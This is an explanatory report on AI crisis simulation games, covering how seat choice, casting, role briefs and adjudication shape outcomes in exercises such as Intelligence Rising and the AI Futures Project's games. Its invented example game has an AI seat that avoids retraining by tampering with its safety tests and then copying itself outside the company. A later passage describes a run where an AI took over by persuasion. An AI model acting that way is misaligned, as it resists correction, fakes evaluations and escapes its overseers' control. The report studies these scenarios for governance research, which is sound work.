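# How the Assignment of Roles Shapes the Results of AI Crisis Simulation Games

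## What is an AI crisis game, and what does assigning a role involve?

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people act out a dangerous period in AI development. One player represents the US government, another represents China's, and others represent the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In some games, one player plays an AI system. Over a few hours, the players bargain, make decisions and face the consequences. Organisers use games because the events have not happened yet and would depend on how several parties react to one another. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that such chains of reactions are too hard for one expert to think through alone.

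The format comes from the military wargame, a game of conflict or crisis in which human decisions change what happens next. Prussian officers developed the modern wargame in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), and other armed forces soon copied it for training and planning. Military organisers usually call the players on their own side Blue and those playing the adversary Red. Most AI crisis games are tabletop exercises, facilitated discussion games in which players in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario, usually over several rounds in one day. Many tabletop exercises are also wargames, but some are not, because the players' decisions don't change what happens next.

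There are published accounts of repeated play for three families of AI game. One is Intelligence Rising, which academics at Cambridge, Wichita State University and elsewhere run and have been developing since 2018. It normally has four teams, two playing governments such as the United States and China and two playing technology companies (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*).

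The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of very fast AI progress. It has run its own four-hour exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The roles include the US president, China, the head of a leading AI company and the AI.

The American research organisation RAND runs a series of games about the aftermath of AI emergencies. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, it reports hundreds of simulations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Players typically take the roles of members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, senior officials who advise the president, so they all represent the same government.

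### One game, from briefing to debrief

In an AI crisis game, a seat is any party to the crisis that has at least one player. A hypothetical game might have four players, one in each seat: the US government, the Chinese government, an American AI company and the company's newest AI system. A fifth person, the adjudicator, decides whether the players' actions succeed and what results. In small games, the adjudicator is usually also the facilitator, who keeps time and leads the discussion.

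The game opens with a briefing in which all the players learn that it is next spring and the company has an AI system that does most of the work of its research engineers. Each player then gets a brief, a sheet with the role's goals, powers and private information. The US player wants to stay ahead of China and avoid a disaster at home. The Chinese player must not fall further behind. The company's player wants to release the system before a rival does and to keep the government from taking over the company. Only she knows about a memo in which two testers say they suspect the system of hiding results. The AI's player has one overriding goal, to avoid retraining. The company never intended that goal and would reject it, which makes the system a misaligned AI.

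In each round, players first negotiate, either all together or privately in smaller groups. They then commit to actions, some public and some private, and submit the private ones as notes that only the adjudicator reads. The adjudicator rules on all the actions, perhaps by rolling a die, and reads out an update on the state of the world.

In the first round the US player publicly tightens controls on chip exports. The Chinese player publicly proposes talks and privately orders the theft of the AI system. The company's player assures the US player that all is well and keeps the memo to herself. The AI's player writes that the system will tamper with the tests the company uses to check it. The adjudicator gives the theft an even chance of success, rolls, and announces that it failed and that the Americans noticed. She judges that the tampering works, and tells only the AI's player.

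The US player then refuses talks because of the theft. The system has passed its tests, and the company lets it train its own successor. In the last round, the Chinese player offers a joint pause. The US player asks the company whether the system is safe, hears that it passed every test, and turns the offer down. The AI's player copies the system to computers outside the company. The adjudicator rules that the copying succeeds, and the game ends with nobody in control of the AI and the two governments not speaking.

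A debrief follows, in which players reveal their hidden goals and private actions, explain their thinking, and dispute rulings they found implausible. Avin and colleagues call this stage crucial, partly because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Real games follow this outline but vary in pace and size. Early versions of Intelligence Rising had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In later versions, every team commits to its moves before learning what the others have chosen, and each gets only two policy actions per turn, so that attention is scarce. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played in the AI Futures Project's exercise, describes 30-minute rounds that each cover a few months. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a large event with about 40 players and a single game master.

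RAND's format is the outlier. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour session for ten to 16 people, in which the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND scripted this development in advance, and the players' advice to the president cannot prevent it, so the exercise is closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame in the strict sense.

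### The four choices

Assigning roles involves four decisions: which parties get seats, who fills each seat (the casting), what each brief contains, and who adjudicates. Organisers often make all four in one afternoon. In the invented game, changing any one of them could have produced a different ending.

If the organisers drop the AI's player and keep everything else, the adjudicator must decide how the system behaves, while also handling three other players and having no stake in the system's survival. Nobody sends a note about tampering, so the tests reveal a problem in the second round and the company has to admit it. When China offers a pause, the US player then has a reason to accept. The real families of games differ in how they determine the AI's behaviour. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player acts for the AI, and Adler rolled dice to learn what his system valued. In Intelligence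 Rising, the facilitator determines how safe an advanced system is. In Robot Insurgency, the script sets the AI's conduct.

Suppose the AI has its player again, but the company's role goes to a former safety regulator instead of a start-up founder, with the same brief. She reads the memo, thinks of the inquiries she has sat through, and calls Washington in the first round. How much a player's background can shape a role depends on how well people know that role. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but far fewer could say the same of a technology chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory. Players in those roles have to fill the gaps with their own experience and guesswork.

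Changing a single line of the brief can matter as much as changing who plays the role. If the founder plays the company again, but the goal changes from "keep the government from taking over the firm" to "make sure nobody can blame the firm for a disaster", the founder shares the memo so that the firm doesn't carry the liability alone. Some organisers write much tighter instructions than others. The early version of Intelligence Rising asked players to pursue their role's goals realistically but not too cautiously, with about one action in ten being something they gave only a 10 percent chance of happening. Its designers later added formal victory conditions for each team and loss conditions that all teams share. RAND asks for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. The less the brief specifies, the more the result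 depends on who plays the role, so the effects of the brief and the casting are hard to judge separately.

The adjudicator has no seat, but her ruling that the testers would miss the tampering decided the invented game. A colleague with more faith in testers might have given them an even chance, and they might then have caught it on the die roll. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, which relies on professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, which follows rules and data fixed beforehand. It places between them a semi-rigid form, in which the adjudicator can overrule the rules, and a consensual form, in which players and adjudicators decide together. The ministry also cautions that an adjudicator can become the "dominant player". Rigid rules reduce that danger during play, but whoever wrote them had to make the same judgements earlier.

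AI games rely heavily on free judgement because nobody has data on how a superhuman system behaves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their facilitators handled some questions differently, such as what happens when a state tries to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system proves to be. The answer to either question can easily determine how a game ends.

### What a game yields

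People who report "what happened" in a game may mean any of four things. The most quotable is the end state, which is the condition of the world when play stops. One early game of Intelligence Rising, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and press reports that someone had built AGI. The AI Futures Project also summarises its runs by end state, saying that most end with superintelligence, sometimes obedient and sometimes misaligned, and a few with a world war.

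A game also produces specific decisions, such as the company's silence about the memo, and the reasons players give for them. In the invented game, the founder might explain at the debrief that she feared nationalisation more than she feared the system. RAND's reports are based almost entirely on this kind of discussion. Notetakers record which issues the players' judgements depended on, and which capabilities and ready-made plans the players wished they had. The last kind of result is what players learn, which the organisers of Intelligence Rising try to measure with surveys before and after play, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* page.

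Some of these outcomes are more fragile than others. An end state depends on every ruling and die roll, so a small early change can overturn it. A first-round decision comes before most of those and mainly reflects the player and the brief. An analyst can learn more from players' reasons than from either, provided that someone writes them down at the time. Intelligence Rising's facilitators had a form for recording each game's events but completed it for 17 of the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, so much of their published account draws on memory.

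Which outcome matters depends on the game's purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence separates "learning" games, which train people, from "discovery" games, which inform a decision, and repeats advice from a 1966 US Naval War College manual to make one of these the primary aim. Casting works differently in each. An expert on Chinese politics would learn little from playing China, while an American engineer might learn a great deal, partly from making mistakes. In a discovery game, the engineer's mistakes would enter the findings as if they were facts about China. Organisers of learning games also have a legitimate reason to steer the story. If the lesson is that races are dangerous, a facilitator may nudge the story until the danger appears, so the outcome is poor evidence that races end that way.

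The AI games mix teaching and discovery. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, but they also draw strategic lessons for policymakers from it. The AI Futures Project's exercise is meant to teach its players, and it also contributed to the AI 2027 forecast. RAND's series is the most clearly designed for discovery, and its organisers sought a wide range of participants to get a wider range of ideas.

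### The causal question

A run is one complete play of a game, and it produces a result for only one combination of seats, people, briefs and adjudicator. The four alternative endings above are easy to write because the game is invented. After a real game, nobody can go back to the briefing, give the company role to someone else and see how the result would have differed.

Repeating a game a few times is of limited help. Different people choose differently in the same situation, and chance also affects the outcome, so two runs with identical roles and briefs can end very differently. The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and recommends running several games before drawing firmer conclusions. The number needed can be large. If one version of a game ends in catastrophe half the time and another 70 percent of the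 time, an organiser would need roughly 90 runs of each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real effect). Intelligence Rising's 43 games took almost four years, and the players, the facilitator and the choice between online and in-person play varied between them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario about AI-designed viruses, which involved 119 participants.

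Organisers could design games for comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification of policy games by the researcher Bartels, in which one type, the "alternative conditions" game, tests how changing the players' situation changes their decisions. Robot Insurgency comes close to testing the effect of casting in this way. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people. One group had three current or former senior officials and eight government staff, while another had no senior officials and nine junior analysts. But Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario and the available options between runs, and they looked for what the discussions had in common. If the officials and the junior analysts had disagreed, it would have been impossible to tell whether the difference came from the players or from the changes to the game.

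## How does a role brief change what players believe and do?

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times but could not separate the effect of the players from the effect of a changing scenario. Economists and psychologists have isolated the effect of roles in much simpler games by keeping the information the same, varying the roles and recording what people then believe and do. Their experiments suggest that a brief gives players a goal, as organisers intend, but also changes how they interpret the facts, which organisers can easily miss.

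### The same facts, read from two sides

*Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation* (Cyert, March and Starbuck, 1961) tested whether people who estimate costs or sales implicitly assume that errors in one direction will hurt them more than errors in the other. A person who estimates costs gets into trouble when a project runs over budget but seldom when it comes in under, so a high estimate is safer, while a person who forecasts sales is safer with a low one. A second experiment tested biased and unbiased payoffs explicitly. Avin and colleagues, who cite the paper in arguing for role-play, report that people with the same data gave significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to act out.

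That result leaves open whether people only adjust the number they announce or come to believe it. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) tested the belief itself. In the experiment, two people bargained over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. Before bargaining, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the Texas judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus, so neither had a reason to misstate it.

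The MIT lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe the rest of the procedure. The defendant started with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the lawsuit counted as $1. Each pair had six five-minute rounds to settle. If their bids overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied, and each side paid $25,000 in total fees. A plaintiff who settled at the judge's figure in the first round took home $3.06, while one who never settled took home 56 cents.

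The experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file. Others learned it just before the bargaining, after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair, so their role could not affect their reading. In earlier studies by the same researchers, the people whose guesses most favoured their own side were the least likely to settle. But this may have been because some people are stubborn, and both guess in their own favour and refuse to compromise. The new design rules out that explanation, because stubborn people should be equally common in both groups.

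Pairs who knew their sides from the start were more prone to deadlock, and the researchers concluded that the biased reading caused it. Autor notes that the assignment of roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for what the two sides believed. In other words, the role affected the bargaining mainly through those beliefs.

The most likely mechanism is selective reading. A person who knows she is the plaintiff notices the driver's mistakes, gives them weight and remembers them. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe an earlier experiment in which each side recalled more arguments for its own position than for the other, and expected a judge or jury to find its own arguments better. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also trace the bias to selective evaluation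 of information. It is less clear how much of this happens during the reading itself. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, pointed out that earlier experiments that found biased fairness judgments could not determine this.

Offering money for accurate predictions does not seem to remove people's bias towards their assigned side. Stark and Milyavsky report a study in which students playing prosecutor or defence counsel could earn 100 euros by accurately predicting a court's ruling, but their predictions still leaned towards their own side.

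### From belief to deadlock

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit in a follow-up experiment with 98 MBA students, who bargained for points towards a course grade. Everyone learned their role before reading. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both sides also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the other 26 pairs, the plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 percent of pairs never settled. Among the pairs that listed weaknesses, the average gap was $4,676 and one pair failed to settle.

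If both sides care only about money, a large enough gap between their guesses of the judge's award can prevent a settlement. Settling in the first round saves each side $25,000 in fees, so some deal suits both as long as the plaintiff's guess is no more than $50,000 above the defendant's. Each failed round reduces that saving by $5,000 per side, so the limit falls to $40,000 in the second round. The ten pairs who never settled were $41,800 apart on average. For a pair with exactly that gap, a deal could look better to both sides than waiting for the judge only during the first five minutes.

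These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to AI games, because the lawsuit had two players, one sum of money and a right answer in a sealed file. Players in an AI game also hold private information, so a company and a government may disagree about a system's safety because they know different things. But people in AI games often study the situation after they know whose side they are on, which is what caused the harm in the lawsuit. In some early games of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes, partly to develop the role. In others, players chose from the available roles and did their own background reading on them.

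That preparation makes players better informed, but it may also make them more partisan. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that extra background information increased role bias in people's judgments of fairness, while bargaining reduced it. If the same holds in AI games, a detailed brief would increase disagreement between players at the start, and negotiation would partly reduce it. Given identical briefs, a game with short negotiation phases would then end in more conflict than one with long phases.

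An organiser could easily check for this by asking players for private estimates, such as the chance that the company's AI is misaligned or that China would honour a pause. She could ask once after giving everyone the common scenario but before assigning roles, and again after the players had read their briefs. Any shift among players who received no new facts would be due to the role.

Warning players about the bias is unlikely to help. When Babcock and colleagues told bargainers about it, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed, and the bargainers seemed to expect the bias in their opponents but not in themselves. Making people list the weaknesses in their own case works better, though less reliably than the results from MBA students suggest. Stark and Milyavsky tried this with 468 students from twelve American law schools, randomly assigned to represent the plaintiff or the defendant.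 The exercise reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the court's award but not in their views of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky also review work by other researchers, who could not reproduce the benefit among practising lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases.

It isn't clear that an organiser should want to remove the bias. Real litigators are also overconfident about their cases, and the head of a real AI company presumably reads a worrying safety memo optimistically, so a biased player may represent that person more realistically than a neutral analyst would. The bias becomes a problem when a report on the game presents the player's opinion as expert judgement. If the company's player says in round two that the safety tests were adequate, that is some evidence of how companies justify a release to themselves, but very weak evidence that the tests were adequate.

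### How one player's brief affects the others

A brief can change the behaviour of people who never read it. Autor's slides describe an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which students acted as detectives and suspects in a mock theft of $100, which only some of the suspects had carried out. The experimenters told some detectives that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 percent were. All the detectives had the same goals, to get a confession and to judge guilt correctly. The percentage they were told substantially affected whom they believed guilty at the end.

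The detective's expectation also affected observers who only heard recordings. They judged 40 percent of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30 percent when the detective had expected innocence. They also found suspects more defensive when the detective had expected guilt. The difference in guilty verdicts falls a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it deserves some caution, but the pattern makes sense because detectives who expect guilt press harder, and people under pressure sound evasive.

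The same loop can easily arise in an AI game. Suppose the US brief mentions that Chinese proposals for talks have usually been a cover for espionage. The US player responds to the first proposal with suspicious questions, the Chinese player takes offense, and the adjudicator sees a hostile China and rules accordingly. A report on that game might record China's unwillingness to compromise as a finding, even though it began with a passing remark in the US brief.

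The role may also affect players after the game ends. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) discusses people who hold two roles in turn, such as an auditor who first argues that a client should keep her firm and then has to report on the client's prospects. The arguments she made in the first role come to mind more easily in the second and bias her judgment. A player who has defended a company's decisions during the game is in a similar position at the debrief, when the facilitator asks what everyone learned about AI policy. It would be useful to compare players' opinions with those of people who watched without playing a role.

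### Playing to win and playing the role

Briefs also differ in what they treat as good play. Someone who plays to win looks for the move that the rules and the adjudicator will reward most, while someone who plays the role looks for the move the real official would make, even if it is timid or mistaken. Two US players could follow the same brief faithfully and still act differently. One who wants to win might take over every AI company in the first round, because the adjudicator will probably allow it. The other, who wants to be a believable president, would think about Congress, the courts and the next election, and might well settle for a task force.

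Most AI games ask for a mixture of realism and goal-seeking. Avin and colleagues, for example, told players to pursue their goals realistically. They wanted realism because insights are more likely to be relevant when a game captures the essential behaviour of the real system. But they also wanted surprises, and the more structured version of their game gave players an incentive to compete. Each organisation had limited AI "talent" and rolled one die for every unit it put into a project. The designers hoped this scarcity would create tension and push players towards more creative solutions. The formal victory conditions later used in Intelligence Rising also reward goal-seeking.

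How closely a player should imitate a real leader depends on what the organiser wants to find out. If she wants to know whether a government has any workable way of stopping a race, she needs a player who will look for one, even among options that no sitting president would consider. Predicting what a government would probably do requires a player who also reproduces the president's blind spots, and a brilliant player can spoil the result by seeing options the president would miss. Green's forecasting studies, for instance, depend on players behaving roughly as the real parties would.

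Players in the same game can also differ in which of the two styles they use. A player in the Chinese seat who is trying to win may do far better or far worse against an American player who is trying to be realistic than against one who is also trying to win. The organiser then learns how someone playing to win does against someone imitating a government, and it is hard to draw conclusions about the two governments from that.

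### Plan A and Optimal China

Two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, both described by one person who played in them, differ mainly in which government got an unusual brief. The first resembled a scenario that the project calls Plan A. The US government was more competent, and more worried about AI, than the participants expected the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the unusually competent and worried one. It regarded both existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players, such as the AI companies, the safety community and Europe, acted as people expected their real counterparts to act.

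In Plan A the humans won easily. In Optimal China the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes this to leverage. The United States has more computing power for AI and more influence over other countries. If it refuses a deal, its fallback is to carry on and probably win the race, at some risk that the AI takes over. China's fallback is to lose the race. So when the US proposed a pause in Plan A, China was happy to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In Optimal China, the Chinese government wanted the pause. It could lead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, and still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of takeover.

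This is a good argument, and a reader can judge most of it without knowing how either game ended. The two endings are weaker evidence than they seem. If the briefs made no difference and humans won half of all games, a human win followed by an AI win would still happen one time in four.

Moving from Plan A to Optimal China also changes two things at once, because the Chinese government becomes worried and competent and the American government no longer is. The second change alone may explain the loss. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the game, with the unusual brief given to neither government, only the American one, only the Chinese one, or both. The project's standard exercise might serve as the "neither" version, and most of its runs end in superintelligence, sometimes under human control and sometimes not. Compared with those runs, Optimal China may show only that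 a worried Chinese government doesn't prevent an outcome that is often bad anyway.

Other differences could have produced the same pair of endings. The account doesn't name the players, in keeping with the event's confidentiality rule, so outsiders can't tell whether a shrewd negotiator played the US in one game and a passive one played China in the other. The AI's goals may also have differed, since the AI's player draws them from a range that includes friendly, misaligned and mixed goals. In Optimal China, the draw produced an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. The AIs then exploited conflicts between humans to advance their goals, and the participant came away thinking that an AI can take over by persuasion quite early in the game. An AI with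 milder ambitions might have let a weak China get by.

China also had little time to close a gap in computing power or win over a reluctant rival, because Optimal China began about nine months before superintelligence. An earlier start might have helped China more than it would have helped the US, whose advantages were available on the first day.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, agrees that China's position was rough but thinks its player could have been bolder, above all by pressing harder for a deal early on. Whether that is a flaw depends on the game's purpose. A cautious China might be an accurate portrayal of Beijing, but the name Optimal China implies a test of the best that such a government could do, and timid play undermines that test. Plan A's result is somewhat more informative than Optimal China's, even though each comes from a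 single run, because one win can show that a workable strategy exists, at least against those players and under those rulings, while one loss shows only that a particular attempt failed.

Semafor reported that Kokotajlo's group, which organised the game, is advocating a temporary US-China pause on the most advanced AI research. Nothing in the account suggests that this affected any ruling. Still, people who believe that an American-led pause would work are likely to find its success in a game plausible. A sceptic running the same scenario might have made China cheat or Congress refuse.

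### What "if this government behaved so" means

The Plan A exercise suggests that if the US government were this worried and this competent, and proposed a pause, other countries might well accept and humans might keep control. The brief set those conditions, so the game could not test how likely they are. Ten more human victories would raise confidence that a willing US government could get a pause, but would not show that the government is any more likely to be willing.

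Suppose a long series of games persuaded someone that a US government willing to pursue a pause would secure one 90 percent of the time. If that person sees a 10 percent chance of such a government appearing, their forecast for a pause by this route is 9 percent. Someone who read only the game reports might put the chance of a pause at 90 percent.

The published version of the scenario is open about this. In announcing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals still have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the individual authors' own odds at only 3 to 15 percent.

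Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. That objection would be decisive against a forecast, but it is too strong against a conditional scenario, because assuming a willing government is a reasonable way to find out what would stop that government next.

His more specific complaints are stronger because they would apply even if Washington wanted a deal. The concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, would be the hardest for Washington to make. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. And an alarmed president would still need Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centres. A brief that describes the US government as "competent"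 can unintentionally remove this domestic obstacle, and a Chinese player who accepts almost any deal removes the other two.

The length of the game also affects who counts as the winner. According to Friedman, the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. An exercise that stops soon after the signing would record a human victory even if the agreement later failed.

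## What do players do when cast as AI companies and governments?

Plan A and Optimal China are each based on a single run, but three facilitators ran Intelligence Rising 43 times under nearly constant rules and then described how players in each role tended to behave. They saw that companies advocated safety but neglected it, governments reacted late, and no player held back a finished system. Each of these patterns could come from the role, the player's briefing, the individual player or a rule, and the rules explain more of them than the findings alone suggest.

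### How Intelligence Rising works

Players in the standard game represent the US and Chinese governments and two companies, usually Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent. Microsoft and Baidu sometimes replace them, and facilitators can add another company if there are more players, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Most teams have two or three members. In the first structured version, which Avin and colleagues describe, each of eight players had a named role, such as China's minister of national defence or the head of Alphabet's AI lab, and a sheet about that character. According to the players' slides for a later version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, people are simply assigned to a country or company and asked to "try to embody the character".

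Every team has scores for hard power (its military), soft power (its influence), cyber power, budget and AI "talent", which covers researchers, data and computing power. A round takes about half an hour and represents two years, and a game lasts four to six rounds. Each team takes two actions per round, at least one of which must be public, and must assign all its talent to research or products. The facilitator settles uncertain actions by rolling six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success. If each unit of talent adds a die, as in the early version, and one success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time and a project with six units succeeds 91 percent of the time. Talent is therefore valuable, and teams tried to gain it through university scholarships, extra visas and new research hubs abroad.

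Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries unlock others. The tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in ever more complex environments. Discoveries also give players resources. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. The fourth and highest level contains AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised AI tools. Either would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

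A team can win by safely developing one of these top-level systems or by keeping one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a top-level system without enough safety work.

No player acts for the AI. When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy in the same round, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 percent with one deployment, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three. The facilitators' worry about several teams finishing together therefore follows from their rule of rolling separately for each team. If the systems shared the same safety research and would succeed or fail together, three deployments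 would be hardly more dangerous than one.

### How the facilitators reached their findings

Five of the 43 games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI risk. Those games had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups booked the other 38, usually for eight to 12 people. These groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the United States. None took place in China, although eight were fully remote.

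The players knew far more about AI than the public does. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, most were training to do so.

The facilitators also rated the presence of 11 themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, on their record forms. These forms cover only 17 games, so the study relied on structured recall. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour in the games and changes in their own views. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the facilitators grouped these items on a virtual board and agreed on labels.

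This procedure limited the influence of any one facilitator's memory, but it could not recover details that nobody had written down. The findings are mostly phrased as "in most games" or "in quite a few games" rather than given as counts. The three also compared notes regularly during those four years, so their recollections are not independent, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge.

The study links most of its patterns to particular game mechanics. The table below adds other explanations that fit the same behaviour.

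| Pattern | Seat or brief | Person | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Companies compete for the same researchers and customers | Players may expect companies to race | Teams must use all their talent every round, and discoveries bring in more |
| Companies promote safety but underfund it | Companies need the goodwill of governments | Many players know the arguments for safety | Safety research uses up one team's talent and helps every team |
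| Nobody delays deployment | The brief makes developing the system a goal | Players may portray companies as reckless | Waiting in the last round cannot win the game |
| Governments react late | Companies do most of the research | Few players seem to have been officials | Each government gets two actions every two years |
| US policy swings | The president changes during the game | Players differ on how a Republican would govern | The US has an election every two rounds |
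| National blocs form | Each state usually has one home company | Players assume that Chinese companies obey Beijing | Taking over a US company requires extra dice rolls |
| Agreements break | Each side fears that the other will win | Some players enjoy intrigue | Teams have secret actions, and the facilitator may privately offer each one a chance to defect |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | A rival's system threatens the state's survival | Players may dislike losing | Nobody can retaliate after the last round |
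| China is careful about AI safety | A country that is behind gains from a slower race | Western players are unsure how to portray China | China has no elections and can easily take over its companies |

### Safety in public, speed in private

Company teams spent much of the negotiations telling governments, including the rival government, how important AI safety was, but they put most of their talent into making AI more capable. They turned to the missing safety research only when a top-level system was close, and tried to get a government to pay for it.

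Under these rules, players give up little by speaking up for safety, and doing so can help them. In one online game, according to an account its players published, Alphabet's player used soft power to market the company as responsible, hoping to attract more talent. Safety research is less rewarding for the team that does it, because the talent could have gone into a product that earns money, while everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster. Economists would expect each company to leave the research to others, and real companies have a similar incentive. The game shows that people respond to this incentive, but it provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is in real life, because the designers set the trade-offs.

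Scoring cannot fully explain why players race. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020, before the designers had added formal victory conditions, that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology as hard as they could, even after earlier advances had proved risky. However, teams in that version already competed for talent, so a better test would let them leave talent idle without penalty and see whether they still raced.

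The players' backgrounds make the neglect of safety more surprising. If people mainly acted on their own convictions, teams full of people from AI governance should have run unusually careful companies. The pressures of the role may have outweighed those convictions. But people who worry about AI risk often distrust AI companies too, and a player who believes that a chief executive would cut corners will do the same to play the part well. If that explains the neglect, the games show what the AI safety community thinks of AI companies. An organiser could test the two explanations by asking each company player beforehand what the real company would do and what they would do in its place. If the player then acted more recklessly than either answer, the game itself probably contributed to the recklessness.

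### Why nobody waited

Gruetzemacher and colleagues highlight that no team in the games they observed delayed deploying a top-level system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

The rules favor deploying over waiting. Suppose a team in the last round leads in none of the powers and its system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. The team has a 60 percent chance of winning if it deploys and no chance if it waits, because there is no next round. Waiting can make sense earlier in the game, but only when rivals are slow. Suppose another round of safety work would raise the chance that the system is safe from 60 to 80 percent, but the team cannot win if a rival finishes first. A team that cares only about its own victory should then wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below 25 percent, since three-quarters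 of 80 percent is 60 percent.

A team that mainly wanted the world to survive could instead decline to deploy in the last round, lose nothing it cared about, and hope that the other teams did the same. Most real companies never face a last round. They may fear that a rival will overtake them, but they will still exist next year if they hold a product back.

In the published online game, China ended up with an overwhelming lead in cyber power. Its player then chose to spend years checking the safety of its AI services before fully deploying them. This doesn't contradict the facilitators' claim, because it was part of the closing story, when China had no serious rival and the system had no particular fault. But it does suggest that players rush because of rivals and time pressure, and become patient once both are gone.

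Players sometimes paused development before anyone reached the top level. The facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". No team that reached the top level gave it up.

The number of games also limits the claim. If about 40 teams faced the choice and none waited, the true rate of waiting could still be as high as about 7 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level. That figure applies only to this game as these three people ran it. It also assumes the games were independent, although they shared rules and facilitators.

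### Late governments

Government teams mostly reacted to existing problems. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or getting close to building a top-level system. Global stability could fall from its starting value of seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn. Even governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes later neglected it for other goals.

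Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that one cause is their own design, in which companies race ahead and create problems for the state to clean up unless governments act early. Many of these problems are "concerns" written into the technology tree, which come up as companies develop new products and capabilities. Government players therefore have to guess at harms the designers have already listed, with only two actions in two years. A real government has many departments that can work on misinformation and advanced AI at the same time.

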